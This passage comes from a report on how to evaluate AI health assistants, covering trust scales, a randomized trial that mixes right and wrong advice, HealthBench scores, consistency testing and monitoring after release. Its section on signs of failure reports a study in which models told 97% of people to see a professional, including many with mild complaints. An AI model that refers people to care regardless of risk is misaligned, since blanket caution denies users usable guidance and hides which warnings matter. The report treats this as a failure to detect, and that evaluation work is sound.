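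The best existing scale for this purpose is probably the one in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026). It has five statements about trust and five about distrust, all concerning one piece of advice the person has just received. To validate it, the researchers gave each of 385 British adults one of 27 cases, asked whether they would choose emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care, showed them advice from OpenAI's o3 model, and asked again.

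Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice, trust had a correlation of 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in who switched. The correlation was 0.24 when trust was measured with an older, general scale, though the margins of error overlap. Kopka and colleagues counted any switch as reliance, whether or not the advice was right. Their sample was also well educated, with 60.5% holding a university degree.

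A developer could use this scale to measure whether a new explanation makes people more or less trusting. The developer must also show people some wrong answers to test whether they can tell which answers to trust.

### A randomized test with right and wrong advice

The test could work like this:

1. Recruit people who already ask assistants about their health. At least half should have low health literacy, which means recruiting through clinics and adult education classes as well as online.
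2. Randomly assign them to the current assistant or to a version with the new explanation and hedges.
3. Give each person six invented cases in random order, by voice if they prefer. The advice is right in five and wrong in one.
4. After each case, ask what they would do: stay at home, see someone this week, or go now.
5. Count how often people follow the wrong advice and how often they reject the right advice.

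Clinicians should base the wrong answers on mistakes current assistants make. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test were omissions, so most of the wrong answers should leave out something the patient needs. For the man with a swollen calf after a flight, the right answer is to get a scan today. The wrong answer could be to rest and stretch, written in the same tone and at about the same length.

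If researchers add "I'm not sure" to every wrong answer, they will be testing an assistant that expresses doubt whenever it is wrong. They should hedge wrong answers only as often as the real product does.

Suppose people using the current assistant follow 40% of the wrong advice, and the developer hopes to cut this to 30%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

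Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.30. The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, where 80% power means an 80% chance of detecting an improvement this large if it is real. The result is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 people per group. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 40% to 35%, would require nearly 1,500 per group.

The developer also has to show that people don't reject much more of the correct advice. To rule out a rise of 5 percentage points from a starting rate of 15%, it would need about 800 people per group if each judged one correct answer. Each person judges five, so it needs only around 290 per group if one person's answers are weakly correlated (0.2). So 350 should be enough for both outcomes.

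The table, with invented figures, shows why both are necessary. Its last column uses the earlier measure of discrimination.

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 40% | 15% | 45 points |
| New version, people more selective | 30% | 16% | 54 points |
| New version, people more distrustful of everything | 30% | 25% | 45 points |

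A developer who measured only the first outcome would call both new versions a success.

The test needs about 350 people with low literacy in each group to show whether the new version helps them. Detecting a 10-point difference between its effect on them and its effect on other people would take about four times the original sample, or 1,400 per group.

Participants who read prewritten advice don't have to describe any symptoms, so the test can't show whether they would forget to mention one. Some participants should therefore also discuss a case with the live assistant in its normal interface. Simulated users would be cheaper, but in Bean's experiment they predicted real people's results poorly.

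### The ethics of showing people wrong advice

If the researchers announce at the start that some of the advice is wrong, the comparison stays fair because both groups hear the warning. But people will be more careful than they are at home, so the new explanation will have less room to help. The researchers can instead ask people to agree that some details will be held back until the end.

The reframing trial is a mild precedent for withholding details from participants. Christopher and colleagues told participants that the clinical trial was hypothetical, but not that the presentation they saw would be chosen at random. Withholding that could hardly hurt anyone, whereas false medical advice could. Withholding details still seems acceptable if participants know that the cases are invented, nobody gets wrong advice about an illness in their own family, and the researchers correct every error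 before participants leave.

A debriefing sheet is not enough for someone who reads little. A member of staff should go through the wrong answer, give the right one, and use teach-back, since people can go on believing a false claim after a correction. For example:

> We made one of the answers you heard today wrong on purpose. It said a swollen calf after a flight can wait, but it can't, because the swelling could be a blood clot. If that happened to someone you know, what would you tell them to do?

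People who leave early need the same correction on their way out.

Participants may also mistake the test for medical care. A mother with no doctor could reasonably hope that a session about children's fevers will help with her own child's fever. Staff should tell her at the start that it won't, and have a nurse available in case she describes a danger sign.

### What HealthBench measures

Developers mostly publish evidence about their models' replies rather than about what people understand from them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries took part. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model checks that reply against the criteria one at a time. Some criteria concern hedging,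 asking for missing context, or sending people to emergency care.

score = points for the criteria the reply meets ÷ all the positive points available

A rubric might give 10 points for telling someone with chest pain to go to the hospital and 5 for asking when the pain began, and subtract 6 for naming a cause with unjustified certainty. A reply that tells the person to go to the hospital but names a cause too confidently and doesn't ask when the pain began would score (10 − 6) ÷ 15, or 27%.

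The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that at the launch, o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), corrected on September 22, gives these newer scores out of 100, adjusted for reply length.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
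| HealthBench Consensus (criteria physicians agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling," where the remaining differences between top models are a poor guide to quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking further progress. That benchmark may be right for clinicians' tools, but unlike the original, it doesn't cover questions from the public.

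The length adjustment matters because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. Without it, GPT-5.5 would lead GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, 58.4 to 56.9. The adjustment treats 2,000 characters as neutral, but that is roughly 330 words, or two minutes of speech, which is far too long for a frightened parent on the phone.

None of these totals shows how well a model handled uncertainty, missing context or emergencies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models in 2025 were still unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking context, even though their average scores were much better. Developers should publish a separate score for each of these three areas.

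Researchers can pull such subsets from developers' existing results. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for 610 mental health conversations and compared 20 models. The top five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, were statistically tied at 61% to 63%. Three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly below their predecessors.

Three models graded every reply. They ranked the 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient grader gave scores about 12 points higher than the strictest. A score of 60% is therefore useful for comparing models scored by the same grader, but means little by itself. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that criteria such as "does not overstate certainty" are too vague to apply without further judgment.

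Flathers and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support. The scores are based only on text. A reply earns points for asking whether the child is drinking, even if the mother says yes because of one sip at breakfast, and for recommending the emergency room, whether or not anyone goes.

Comparisons with doctors have the same limitation. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians gave higher ratings to replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, and found that it less often missed a danger sign or failed to ask for context. But unlike many free users, the physicians who rated these replies could tell which sentence mattered most.

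Newer tests cover more of the conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) grades all of an assistant's replies together, including whether they are clear and suitably brief. It still grades a transcript, and nobody asks patients what they understood.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmark scores also don't show how consistent a model is. In Bean's experiment, two people got conflicting advice about a brain bleed, which a test that tried only one wording once could easily have missed.

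*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently AI models answer 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, it succeeded on 85.8% of the sets on average.

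Even so, the models did better than they would have if their mistakes were random. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The models' mistakes must cluster in certain questions, so developers can find weak spots by repeating a question in different words.

The 85.8% figure does not apply to health advice. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Smaller, faster models were much less consistent, and one succeeded on only 18.6% of the sets. People who can't afford a doctor probably can't afford the best model either, so developers should test the free version just as thoroughly.

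A developer could ask each question about danger signs in at least four wordings, four times each, and pass the case only if every reply is safe.

### Monitoring after release

OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT. Automated monitors check the replies for possible factual errors, and the share of replies with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI does not say what the share was. With billions of health messages a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of flagged replies. A monitor that looks for false statements may also miss omissions, and it can't detect what people did next.

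Clinicians should read a sample of conversations, with names removed. A random sample would contain few emergencies. If 1% of conversations involve one, measuring a 5% miss rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 456 emergencies, or about 45,600 conversations. Sampling more heavily from conversations that mention danger signs, then adjusting the totals to correct for this, would be more efficient. The sample must still include some other conversations, because they may contain emergencies that the assistant missed.

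The developer should also ask callers, if they agree, what happened after the call. A few days after the mother's call, a recorded voice could ask her, "Did your child see a nurse or doctor after we talked?" People whose children became very ill may be the least likely to answer, so clinic records would help where families allow their use. During the call, the assistant can also record how many danger signs people name correctly at the first teach-back.

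Follow-up calls would make the draft opening explanation slightly inaccurate, because it tells people that nobody will call to check on them. A mother who gets one call might wait for another if her child gets worse. The message should tell her that the call is for research and that nobody is monitoring her child.

An average can hide a group that gets much worse advice. If an assistant misses 4% of emergencies among 95% of its users and 20% among the 5% who speak a less common language, the overall rate is 4.8%, which looks fine. Developers know which language people use, but usually not how educated they are. They can ask volunteers about their schooling and how often they need help reading material from a doctor, but should not guess either from spelling.

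### Signs of failure

Referrals that hardly vary with risk are among the easiest problems to detect. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 227 real patient questions. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, although the researchers had rated a third of the questions as suitable for self-care or a delayed visit.

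The models did better than that figure suggests. Reis and colleagues also graded each answer on five levels, from no disclaimer to urgent referral, and all four models used more urgent wording for more urgent questions. Three of them still told people outright to see a professional, or to do so urgently, in 88% to 89% of answers. Even if they did this for every more serious question, they must also have done it for nearly two thirds of the mild ones. A developer could use the same five levels to check its own assistant every month.

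| Sign | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Nearly every answer has a caveat | People can't tell which answers to doubt |
| Mild and serious cases get referrals equally often | The assistant is not judging risk, or its threshold is far too low |
| Hedged answers are wrong no more often than the others | The hedges do not reflect real doubt |
| People know the limits but follow wrong advice as often as before | They can recite the limits without applying them |
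| People reject more right advice along with the wrong | The warnings have caused general distrust |
| Few people act on urgent referrals | They don't believe the referrals, or can't get to care |
| Benchmark scores rise but follow-up results do not | The replies improved in ways that did not help users |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, a flu epidemic could raise referral rates in every group. A developer should decide before release which results would make it change or withdraw the assistant, because afterwards the developer will be tempted to find an innocent explanation for every sign.
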